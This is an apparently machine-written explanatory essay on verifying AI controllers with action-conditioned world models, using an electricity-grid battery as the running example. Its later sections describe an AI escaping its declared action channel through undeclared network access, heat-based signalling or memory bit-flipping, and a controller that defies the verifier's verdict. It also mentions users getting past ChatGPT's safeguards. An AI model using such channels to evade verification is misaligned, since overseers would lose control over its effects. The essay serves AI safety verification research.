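# Action-conditioned world models: verifying an AI's policy without predicting it

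## What it means to leave the policy out of the world model

A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's surroundings change over time. Engineers use world models to plan, to train controllers in simulation, and to judge whether a system is safe before deployment. An action-conditioned world model takes the AI's actions as inputs and gives the probabilities of what follows from each one. It does not predict which actions the AI will take, although a complete description of the world the AI acts in would seem to include that prediction. A separate procedure combines the model's probabilities with the AI's policy, the rule, such as a trained network, that maps its observations to actions.

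World models in machine learning commonly take actions as inputs. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes world models in general as "predicting action-conditioned consequences". It also warns that accurate prediction alone does not make a system safe, because errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. Basing a proof of safety on such a model is a more ambitious idea.

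### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can reveal faults, but that finding none is little evidence of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. They therefore call for a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes what the AI can bring about. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. The verifier is the procedure that proves or bounds how well a policy meets the specification according to the world model.

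Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, for example that a controller never requests more than a certain current. Harm depends on what the current does once it reaches the grid, so a specification about harm needs a model that includes those effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check, and they want level 8 or above for strong assurance. Their scale for world models puts a black-box learned simulator at level 1 and a model formally verified against the laws of physics at level 4. Any guarantee holds only relative to the model, so their paper gives a simple way to discount it for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model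 should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't seem to prove enough, because they want a model that people can audit, and a successful planner shows only that the predictive knowledge can exist somewhere, perhaps inside a network that nobody can interpret.

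### Where the AI itself goes

The paper's appendix formally defines the AI and the world separately. A policy π takes the sequence of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, because some uncertainty is hard to express as a single probability. Nothing in m refers to π. The verifier takes both and computes or estimates a number between 0 and 1 for how well the pair satisfies the specification. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the world model covers the car's other components, the other road users, the weather and the preferences of the people involved, while the driving system is listed separately.

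Dalrymple and colleagues cite complexity as their reason for wanting a separate world model. They compare their scheme with a rival approach, in which researchers would extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove things about it directly. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a readable model of the world may be easier to get than a readable policy that performs well in it. They treat this as an empirical question to settle domain by domain. Chess favors their argument, though, because its rules are short and complete, whereas an electricity grid's behavior depends partly on the people trading on it. Keeping the world model separate also lets the verifier give its guarantee whatever training method produced the policy, even if the policy stays unreadable.

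The same division appears in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), gives a sample specification that the AI controller must have less than a one in ten thousand chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Checking this means running one world model twice, once with "AIController" in an open slot and once with "DoNothing" there instead. Because the policy is supplied through this slot, the model does not include a prediction of what the policy will be.

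The programme has since changed course, for two reasons that Ammann gives in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. Frontier AI advanced faster than expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" also looks less likely now, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. An interview from ARIA (2025) adds that the competition for the machine-learning money would probably have had no winner, and that many of the capabilities it was meant to buy seemed likely to arrive anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, £22 million now backs eight cybersecurity projects, and the agency has dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems. First-phase projects in that area will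 run to their scheduled end, and the programme finishes at the end of 2027.

This matters for world models because a proof about software often needs only a small one. In the code-translation example of Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. Balancing an electricity grid, which both versions of the thesis name as a possible application, requires a much larger model. The programme's near-term results will probably test its verifiers more than its world models. The technical core has not changed, however. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the desired certificates as showing that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification", and Ammann requires the modelling language to express neural networks, since the systems to verify contain them. The calculation includes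 the actual controller network, joined to the world model, so nobody has to predict what the controller will do.

### A forecast that the policy can contradict

Besides the practical reason of complexity, there is a logical reason to keep the policy out of the world model. Suppose a controller either charges or discharges a large grid battery at each step, and the world model covers everything, including the controller, so it outputs a forecast of the controller's next action. If the controller can read this forecast and is programmed to do the opposite, no forecast can be correct.

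Forecasting a probability instead of a definite action does not help. Suppose the model outputs a probability p that the controller will charge, and the controller charges exactly when p is below one half. The true probability of charging is then 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the forecast is off by at least one half for every p. More data or a faster computer would not fix this, because the controller's action depends on the forecast itself.

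If the chance of charging varied continuously with p, at least one value of p would equal the chance it brings about, because a continuous curve from the interval [0, 1] to itself must cross the diagonal somewhere. But a verifier has to deal with whatever policy it receives, and many policies switch abruptly, so they may have no such value. The problem can arise even when the controller isn't designed to defy forecasts, since a battery that makes money by trading can earn more by not doing what others expect. Hiding the forecast works only while the AI cannot reconstruct it, and an AI with a copy of the world model and enough computing power might run the model and compute the forecast itself.

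### Actions as inputs

Write h for the history, meaning everything observed and done so far, a for the current action and o for the next observation. An action-conditioned world model is then the function

P(o | h, a),

the probability of observing o next, given the history h and the action a. It has an answer for charging and an answer for discharging, and it contains no estimate of which will happen. A contrary controller finds no forecast of itself there to contradict.

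This definition differs slightly from that of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose model takes a state of the world instead of a history. A state may include facts that the AI never observes. With a history, the definition refers only to what the AI has seen and done, which is also the information available to the policy.

The policy, in the same notation, is π(a | h), the probability that the AI takes action a after history h. To get the probability of a whole run, meaning a particular sequence of actions and observations, one multiplies the two functions together step by step:

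P(run) = π(a₁ | h₁) × P(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × P(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × …

Here h₁ is the history at the start, h₂ is h₁ with a₁ and o₁ added, and so on. The factors alternate between policy and world model. The risk is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that end badly, and the verifier compares it with the limit in the specification.

The verifier still examines the policy thoroughly. It has the policy as code or network weights, and can evaluate it on any history or compute bounds on its behavior over many histories at once. Leaving the policy out of the world model removes only the requirement that a description of the outside world also describe the AI.

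### The battery, worked through

Suppose the grid has three conditions (normal, strained and blackout) and the controller can see which one it is in. The world model is a short table.

| Condition now | Action | Normal next | Strained next | Blackout next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Charge | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Strained | Discharge | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Strained | Charge | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
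| Blackout | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Charging draws power, which sometimes strains a normal grid and is dangerous on a strained one. Blackout is permanent. A full model would also need a row for discharging on a normal grid, but none of the policies considered here does that. The specification allows at most a 0.005 probability of blackout within three steps, starting from a normal grid.

A policy that charges when the grid is normal and discharges when it is strained can lead to a blackout within three steps in two ways. The grid may become strained at the first step and fail at the second, with probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. Or it may stay normal at the first step, become strained at the second and fail at the third, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0016. The policy's own factors are all 1 because it never randomises. The total risk is 0.002 + 0.0016 = 0.0036, so the policy passes.

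With the same table, a policy that always charges has a risk of 0.36 × 0.10 = 0.036, about seven times the limit, so the verifier rejects it. If a policy randomises when the grid is strained, charging with probability q and discharging with probability 1 − q, its risk is 0.36 × (0.01 + 0.09q), which stays within the limit as long as q is below about 0.043. A verifier that did not use the policy could not distinguish these cases.

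The contrary controller is possible here too. If it looks up the table and always picks the more dangerous action on a strained grid, it behaves exactly like the policy that always charges. It fails for the same reason, even though every entry in the table remains correct.

A cleverer controller could read the verifier's verdict, then charge its battery from a strained grid if it has passed and discharge if it has failed. A verifier that tried to predict this behaviour exactly and issue the matching verdict would go round in a loop, because passing the controller makes it unsafe and failing it makes it safe. But a verifier that only has to guarantee safety can err on the side of caution. It can check the controller under both verdicts and pass it only if it is safe under both. This controller then fails and, having failed, behaves safely, though a useful battery is left idle.

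The guarantee in the example is narrow. Over four steps, the approved policy breaks the limit, with a risk of about 0.0053. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period and then either verifying it again or moving it to a safe mode, which would suit this battery. Mistakes in the table also use up the margin quickly. By their formula, a model with an error probability of 0.0005 per step has about a 0.0015 chance of going wrong somewhere in three steps. In the worst case, all of that raises the blackout risk, bringing it to 0.0051.

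### Interventions and the screening-off condition

The table is useful only if its numbers describe what happens when the controller takes an action, which can differ from what tends to happen when people see it take that action. An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable to the value a from outside, whereas an observation only records that the variable took that value. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an intervention as changing only what lies downstream of the variable and leaving everything upstream as it was. Someone who sees the battery discharging can infer that the grid was probably strained, since that is when the controller discharges it, but someone who forces it to discharge learns nothing about the condition the grid was already in.

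A verifier needs the probability of each outcome when the action is set from outside, P(o | h, do(a)), because it will combine these probabilities with policies that choose actions for many different reasons. The shorter form P(o | h, a) is equivalent if the history records everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, but a model learned from human operators' logs can easily miss some of these influences.

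Using one table for every policy requires a further assumption, the screening-off condition:

P(o | h, a, π) = P(o | h, a).

Given the history and the current action, what happens next does not depend on which policy chose the action. Charging a normal grid strains it with probability 0.2, whether the careful or the reckless controller does it. This assumes that the controller affects the grid only through its action channel, the declared set of outputs (here, charging and discharging). If the careful controller's computer used much more power than the reckless one's, and drew it from the same weak stretch of grid, the two controllers could take the same action after the same history and still leave the grid in different conditions.

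The condition can also fail because somebody knows the policy. Suppose the grid's operators study the careful controller before they install it, see that it will discharge whenever the grid is strained, and decide to keep fewer reserve generators running. Charging a normal grid might now strain it with probability 0.3. The controller sees the same history as before and takes the same first action. But the chance that the grid becomes strained in time to fail rises from 0.36 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the policy that passed now has a blackout risk of 0.0051, which is over the limit.

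## The case for treating actions as free inputs

A table of actions and outcomes leaves out the influence of grid operators who keep fewer reserves because they have studied the controller's policy. Computer scientists who prove programs correct, engineers who verify trained controllers and theorists who study ideal agents still use such tables, treating actions as free inputs. Their models of the surroundings include a response to every possible action, without any assumption about which one will occur.

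### Machines that cannot refuse an input

A program in a distributed system runs among other programs that its designers do not control. In *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, Lynch and Tuttle (1988) model each component of such a system as an automaton, a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. They sort its actions by what controls when they happen. The automaton controls its output actions, which other components can observe, and its internal actions, which they cannot. Its environment controls its input actions. Lynch and Tuttle require each automaton to be "input-enabled", meaning that it has a move for every input in every state and so can never block one.

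One of their examples is a candy machine with two buttons. Button 1 produces a Skybar, and button 2 produces either a Heathbar or an Almond Joy. The machine's description does not include a prediction of which button a customer will push. Each customer is a separate automaton that outputs button pushes and takes candy bars as inputs. One customer pushes button 2 until a Heathbar arrives and button 1 from then on. To find out what happens, we compose the customer with the machine, matching each output of one with the input of the same name in the other. When composed with a different machine that never dispenses Heathbars, this customer pushes button 2 forever, a result that follows only from the pair and is in neither description alone.

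An action-conditioned world model corresponds to the candy machine, and the policy to the customer. The model must accept every action, but the modeller doesn't need to know what follows from each one, because Lynch and Tuttle allow an automaton to behave arbitrarily after an input it was not designed for. The battery table had no row for discharging on a normal grid, so the modeller can add a row marked "anything may happen". The careful policy, which discharges whenever the grid is strained, still passes because it never discharges on a normal grid. A policy that does will fail until somebody supplies better numbers for that row.

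Engineers who are building a controller, rather than checking a finished one, leave it out of the model for the simpler reason that it does not exist yet. In controller synthesis, they treat the task as a game. The controller picks an action, the environment picks any response the model allows, and the controller wins if the run stays safe. A correct controller is a strategy that wins whatever the environment picks. Lynch and Tuttle's standard of correctness is similar, since an automaton must respond acceptably to every possible pattern of inputs.

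To find a winning strategy, one works backwards from the unsafe states, which count as lost. Any other state is lost if every available action has some response that leads to a lost state. Once no more states qualify, a controller that starts in any remaining state can stay safe by choosing actions for which no response leads to a lost state.

The battery loses this strict game from the start, because charging may strain a normal grid and both actions can black out a strained one. The same backward calculation is more useful with probabilities. Always discharging when the grid is strained gives the three-step risk of 0.0036 already found, and always charging then gives 0.036. Every policy that charges when the grid is normal has a risk in this range, including policies that randomise or depend on the whole history. If the limit were 0.04 instead of 0.005, a verifier could approve all of them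 without looking inside any.

### A neural network and a physical model in a loop

Engineers already verify trained neural networks with the policy and the world model kept apart, though only on small systems. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of such a system as

next state = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) × δ,

where x is the current state, F the physics, u the network's command, ε a disturbance and δ the length of the step. Replacing the controller changes u and leaves F alone. The disturbance can take any value in a stated range, so the model gives a set of possible next states instead of a probability for each.

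The verifier also works with sets, starting with one that contains every state the system might begin in. It passes this set through the network, which gives a set containing every command the network might issue. It then moves the states forward through the physical model under those commands, and the resulting set becomes the starting point for the next cycle. If none of the sets of states touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe for the period covered.

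Passing a set through a network exactly is rarely practical. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, note that for a network of v ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the exact result can have up to 2ᵛ separate pieces, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 192 neurons. They compute a somewhat larger set instead. For each neuron, they find the range of inputs it can receive, fit a quadratic curve to its behavior over that range, apply the curve to the whole set, and enlarge the result by the greatest gap between the curve and the neuron's output. The enlarged set contains every command the network could issue, and possibly some it never would.

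The surplus can make a proof fail. Suppose x is the deviation of the grid's frequency from its target, and a simple network outputs the command −x/2 to correct it. A disturbance then adds anything between −0.1 and 0.1. The deviation starts between 0.8 and 1.0 and must stay between −1 and 1. The table compares the true range with the range a verifier computes if it doesn't track which command belongs to which state.

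| Step | True range | Range if states and commands are treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.40 | −0.25 to 0.70 |
| 3 | −0.08 to 0.30 | −0.70 to 0.93 |
| 4 | −0.14 to 0.25 | −1.26 to 1.38 |

The controller is safe, but by the fourth step the cruder calculation can no longer prove it, because it allows the strongest correction to follow the smallest deviation. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) confirms that approximation errors often compound rapidly when a verifier chains an analysis of the network to an analysis of the physics. Better methods track the link between states and commands, split the starting set into small pieces, or also calculate backwards. Akinwande and colleagues' backward calculation finds every state that some disturbance could carry into the unsafe region.

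The yearly ARCH-COMP competition shows how much these methods can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks.

| System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
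| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s | CORA proved one controller in 412 s and another in 2.3 s |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 12 | 192 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full set of starting states |

The robot benchmark uses one world model with two policies. Both policies are networks of the same size that steer the same simulated robot past the same obstacle, but the designers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with sets of uncertain states. CORA checked the second network in less than a hundredth of the time it took to check the first. The comparison required no change to the robot's equations, and a designer could use it to choose a policy that is easier to verify.

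Spacecraft docking shows that a policy can be much more complex than the world it acts in. Four linear equations describe the spacecraft's motion, while the controller has 512 neurons. Verification was still difficult despite the simple physics. Simulated runs looked stable, but the sets of reachable states that CORA computed grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that varies with distance from the target.

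The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the list of proved, disproved and undecided cases has barely changed since 2025. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on larger physical systems, with certified learned models of up to 72 dimensions. But a leading language model has billions of weights and reads text instead of a dozen measurements. Keeping the policy out of the world model avoids describing it twice, but the verifier must still analyse the policy, and most of the difficulty currently lies in that analysis.

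### Environments without the agent

The theory of universal agents uses the same division with no limit on the size of the world. Its central example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that could learn to act well in any computable environment. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action a and receives a percept e, made up of an observation and a reward. An environment ν takes a sequence of actions and gives the probabilities of the percepts that follow:

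ν(e₁, …, eₜ ‖ a₁, …, aₜ).

The double bar separates what the environment produces from what it receives. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, stress that an environment is "not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts". They also require that no percept depend on actions taken after it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the environment as the product, over all steps, of the probability of the next percept given the history and the current action. Removing all the policy's factors from the formula for the probability of a run leaves this product.

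AIXI does not know which environment it is in. As Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it considers every program that computes percepts from actions and eliminates those whose output conflicts with what has happened so far. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining programs.

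AIXI could not choose between actions using programs that only forecast what it will do, because it needs a prediction of what would follow from each action, including those it rejects. Predicting its choices in general would also require reproducing its calculation over all programs, which no program can do exactly. AIXI is therefore more complex than every environment it considers, but this causes no difficulty because none of those environments has to contain AIXI.

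AIXI is useful to a safety verifier because it shows that an action-conditioned model can represent any computable world that receives the agent's actions and returns percepts. This does not imply that AIXI itself would be safe, since it simply maximises reward. AIXI also cannot represent its own computer as part of the world. Work on agents that predict themselves, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), tries to address this limitation.

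### Estimating the harm of a proposed action

A world model with free inputs can also check actions one at a time, without seeing the policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this use for a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. When another AI proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one reasonable reading of a safety rule. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the action, and a simpler AI with narrower powers may take over. The AI that proposes actions can be a black box of any size.

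Averaging over possible worlds can understate a serious risk. Suppose three theories of the grid have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the chance that an action causes a blackout is 0.02 under the first, 0.10 under the second and 0.40 under the third. The average is 0.059, but the second theory is quite plausible and gives a chance nearly twice as high. A 2025 abstract from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes a more careful method, which bounds the probability of harm under the unknown true theory by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. In this example, a reasonable bound would be at least 0.10.

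Bengio's nonprofit LawZero has since developed a more formal version. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats the predictor's own answers as inputs too. A published price forecast can move the market, so the paper models the release of an answer as an intervention. The predictor learns to answer questions of the form "what is the probability of y, if the system releases the answer q?" Releasing an answer can change only the future, so the intervention must leave every probability about the past unchanged.

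A separate program decides which answer to release. It looks for a value q that remains correct once released:

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)),

where Q is the predictor, y the event in question and x the background information. There may be several such values, or none. The contrary controller of the previous section leaves none, so the program may do better to withhold its answer. The predictor itself has no such difficulty. For each q it can state correctly what the controller would do on reading q, because this statement is conditional and reading it does not make it false.

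The guardrail in this design blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the log-odds by 2.3. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.40 increases them by only 0.44, although this adds eleven times as much risk. A single threshold is therefore strict when harm is rare and lenient when harm is already likely. A specification that caps the total probability of harm would need a separate check.

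The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound multiplies the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error by the factor by which training might increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither number has been measured, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that experiments to test the assumptions are yet to come. The theorem also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor or errors caused by too little data, so a predictor with no hidden aims can still give a wrong probability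 of blackout.

### Three conditions for a sound verdict

A proof or estimate that combines a policy with an action-conditioned world model holds for the real world if the action channel is complete, the screening-off condition holds, and the model is accurate for the actions the policy takes in the situations where it takes them.

The first two conditions allow the same world model to be used for every policy. An incomplete channel violates the screening-off condition because the policy then has effects that its actions don't capture. The operators who cut their reserves also violate it, because they respond to what they know about the policy, and shielding the controller's computer would not stop them.

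The third condition limits the effect of errors in the numbers. If the error probability is ε at each of n steps, the allowance for model error given earlier is at most nε. The careful policy therefore stays within its limit over three steps if ε is at most 0.0004.

This calculation depends only on the entries that the policy uses. The careful policy never charges a strained grid, so the true risk in that row could be 0.90 instead of 0.10 without changing the verdict. But if discharging a strained grid had a blackout risk of 0.014 instead of 0.01, the total would reach 0.00504 and the policy would break the limit. The same model can be used to check a new policy, but that policy may depend on rows that nobody has checked, and a model learned from data is likely to be least accurate on actions that are rare in the data.

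### Effects outside the action channel

Completeness is hard to check because "what the AI does" includes everything about its computer that can affect something else, even the timing of its actions. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP round, three tools proved that a network would bring a pendulum within its limits, and a fourth, immrax, found a violation. Sasaki and colleagues explain that immrax treats the network as adjusting its command continuously, whereas the benchmark updates the command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The physics and the network were identical, so this difference in timing alone reversed the result.

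Power use is a more direct leak for a controller whose computer draws on the grid it controls. In the battery example, the careful policy stays within its limit as long as the probability that charging strains a normal grid is no more than about 0.29. The table puts this probability at 0.20, which leaves room for some extra load from the computer, but it doesn't show how much load the computer adds. Inspecting the policy doesn't show this either, because π(a | h) is a mathematical function, and two programs can compute the same function with very different amounts of work. To count power as an output, a verifier has to examine the program and the hardware as well as the function.

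Heat raises the same problem, since a busy processor makes the cooling system draw more power. Heat can also carry information, because a computer that alternates between heavy load and idling can send a slow signal to a nearby computer that reads its own temperature sensor. The simplest remedy is to make these effects the same for every policy. If the machine always runs at full load and replies at fixed intervals, its power, heat and timing no longer depend on what it is computing. Their effects can then go into the table as part of the surroundings.

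Designers can go wrong by counting writes to memory as internal actions. Lynch and Tuttle forbid composing two automata if an internal action of one is also an action of the other, but nothing enforces that rule on a real machine. If the battery controller keeps notes in a file and a maintenance program later reads the file, each note is an output and belongs in the action channel. On some chips, a program can even alter data that it has no permission to write, because reading one row of memory cells rapidly and repeatedly flips bits in neighbouring rows.

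Bengio and colleagues close part of this channel by giving their predictor no memory that carries over between queries. In a 2025 proposal, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also suggest asking some questions about a hypothetical world in which the AI's computations are external. This discourages plans to tamper with the AI's own code. But an estimate made on that assumption leaves out the real computer's effects on the world, so it cannot be used to check heat, power or memory.

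Undeclared network access is worse than any of these, because it adds actions without any obvious limit. A battery controller with internet access could place trades, write to the grid's operators or start programs on other computers. The table would have no rows for these actions, whereas a warm processor only changes a number in an existing row.

Such a failure also differs from random error, because an AI that gains by finding an undeclared output may search for one. A single success can invalidate the model for the rest of the run, whereas the allowance of nε covers only a model that is slightly wrong at each step, whatever the policy does. The claim that the AI acts only through the declared channel therefore needs its own evidence, from isolated hardware, containment tests and proofs about the software that controls access. These proofs may be among the easier ones to get, because they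 can treat every output of the program behind a connection as a free input, and so show that the connection stays closed whatever that program is.

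## The case for predicting the AI along with everything else

Isolated hardware and constant power use make a real controller behave more like the separate policy in the equations. The opposing view is that the world model should describe the controller as it is. An AI is a program running on a computer, so its actions have physical causes, and a model that leaves those causes out may be wrong about whatever else they affect.

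### An agent made of the same parts as its surroundings

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the view with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He acts on it only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her decision is one more fact about that world, and since she takes only one action, it isn't clear what makes that action better than others that never happen. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". AIXI is dualistic. An embedded agent has no well-defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its environment.

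For a verifier, the parts matter most, because accidents and other people can change them. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, build this into the mathematics in two steps. They begin by storing the agent's code and memory in the environment, so that the agent proposes its next policy and the environment determines what the next policy really is. Then they let the environment run the code as well, which means that the agent gets only as much computing time as its surroundings provide. Separate actions and observations drop out of the formula. It contains only the successive states of the agent, π₁, π₂ and so on, and one distribution ρ over the next state given the earlier ones:

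V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)].

V is the expected value from that point on, u is the utility of what has happened so far, γₜ is the weight given to step t, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a board of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the board can destroy the heart. The agent may drift away from its original cells to avoid them, and Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between it and the rest of the board may soon blur or disappear.

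A milder version of this could happen to the battery controller. Suppose a strained grid makes its computer restart 5% of the time, and a restarting controller charges by default. The verifier approved the careful policy at a risk of 0.0036. With the restarts, the controller charges 5% of the time when the grid is strained, which raises the risk to 0.36 × (0.01 + 0.09 × 0.05) = 0.0052. This is over the limit, even though nobody has changed the code and every entry in the table is still correct.

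An action-conditioned model can account for this particular fault. If "action" means the command the program issues, rather than what the battery then does, the restart belongs in the table. The blackout entry for a discharge command on a strained grid rises from 0.01 to 0.0145, and the verifier correctly rejects the policy. This works because the controller goes back to its old code afterwards. If a power surge altered its stored weights, or an operator updated them, a different policy would control the battery for the rest of the run. The world model would then have to include the contents of the controller's memory, which is part of the AI.

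However, Orseau and Ring concede that going all the way to their formula may be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the loop of action and response and makes the agent's actions harder to reason about. A verifier needs that loop to work out what a given policy would do.

### Self-AIXI

Other researchers have kept the loop and rebuilt AIXI so that it predicts itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) makes the mildest change, with an agent called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI keeps a weighted collection of possible environments. It also keeps a weighted collection of policies it might be running, and raises the weight of those that predicted its past actions well. AIXI searches through all its possible future actions, while Self-AIXI searches only over the next one. It calculates the expected reward of taking each possible next action and then behaving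 as its weighted policies predict, and it chooses the action that scores highest.

Suppose a controller of this kind gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its own policy: that it is the careful policy, and that it is the one that always charges. On a strained grid it discharges, because this lowers the immediate risk of a blackout from 0.10 to 0.01. Discharging has zero probability under the policy that always charges, so that policy's weight drops to zero, and the controller now predicts that it will be careful in future. Each small improvement therefore changes the forecast used for the next decision.

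Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected future reward approaches AIXI's over time, assuming that the true environment is in the first collection and Self-AIXI's own policy is in the second. The proof also requires a technical condition, roughly that Self-AIXI's remaining shortfall isn't much greater after actions it avoids than after those it takes. In experiments with practical approximations, self-prediction did better than planning in three environments and equally well in two.

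The assumption that the collection includes the AI's own policy is hard to meet, because that policy depends on the collection. Adding the missing policy changes the forecasts, which can change the AI's behavior, and the collection may not include the new policy either. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a contrary controller asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to charge, then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the controller charges with probability one half and neither answer is wrong. This avoids the contradiction described earlier, because the controller gets a random answer instead of a published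 number. An ordinary program can only approximate such an oracle, with answers that may change before they eventually settle.

Self-AIXI offers little support for putting the policy into the world model. Its environments still take actions as inputs, and its beliefs about those environments don't depend on its beliefs about itself. It forecasts its own behavior instead of searching through possible future actions, but a verifier that has the policy's code doesn't need a substitute for that search.

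### One distribution for actions and percepts

Joint AIXI removes the separation. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define it as an agent whose hypotheses each generate the whole record, with actions and percepts alternating. To choose an action, the agent calculates the probability of the next percept o from the joint distribution,

P(o | h, a) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h),

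and then plans for the highest expected reward, as AIXI does. The difference is that its own action now counts as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, and they may also make different predictions about the world.

Suppose a joint model of the battery contains two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the grid is strong, charging the battery when the grid is strained causes a blackout with probability 0.02, and engineers who knew this trained the controller to charge 90% of the time. In the other, the grid is weak, the risk is 0.18, and the engineers trained the controller to charge 10% of the time. The average risk is 0.10, as in the original table. But seeing the controller charge is evidence that the grid is strong, so the weights shift to 0.9 and 0.1, and the risk becomes 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036.

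The do(charge) figure of 0.10 applies if somebody installs a new policy that always charges and was designed without any knowledge of the grid. The figure of 0.036 is right for an observer who watches the engineers' controller but hasn't seen its code. A verifier can do better than either figure because it can read in the code that the controller charges a strained grid 90% of the time. It can infer from this that the grid is the strong one, so the risk is 0.02. After that, it learns nothing more about the grid from the controller's individual actions.

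Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's model can fail in a simple environment where each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequence of actions, the probability the model gives to all the correct percepts so far shrinks towards zero, whereas AIXI's own mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive level. The failure is possible because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its own behavior is not among them.

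Wyeth and Hutter point out limits to this result. An adversary picks the actions, no program can compute the sequence, and joint AIXI might never produce it. With its probabilities rescaled to add up to one, the model learns every deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever the actions are. It is an open problem whether the same holds for environments that involve chance, such as an electricity grid.

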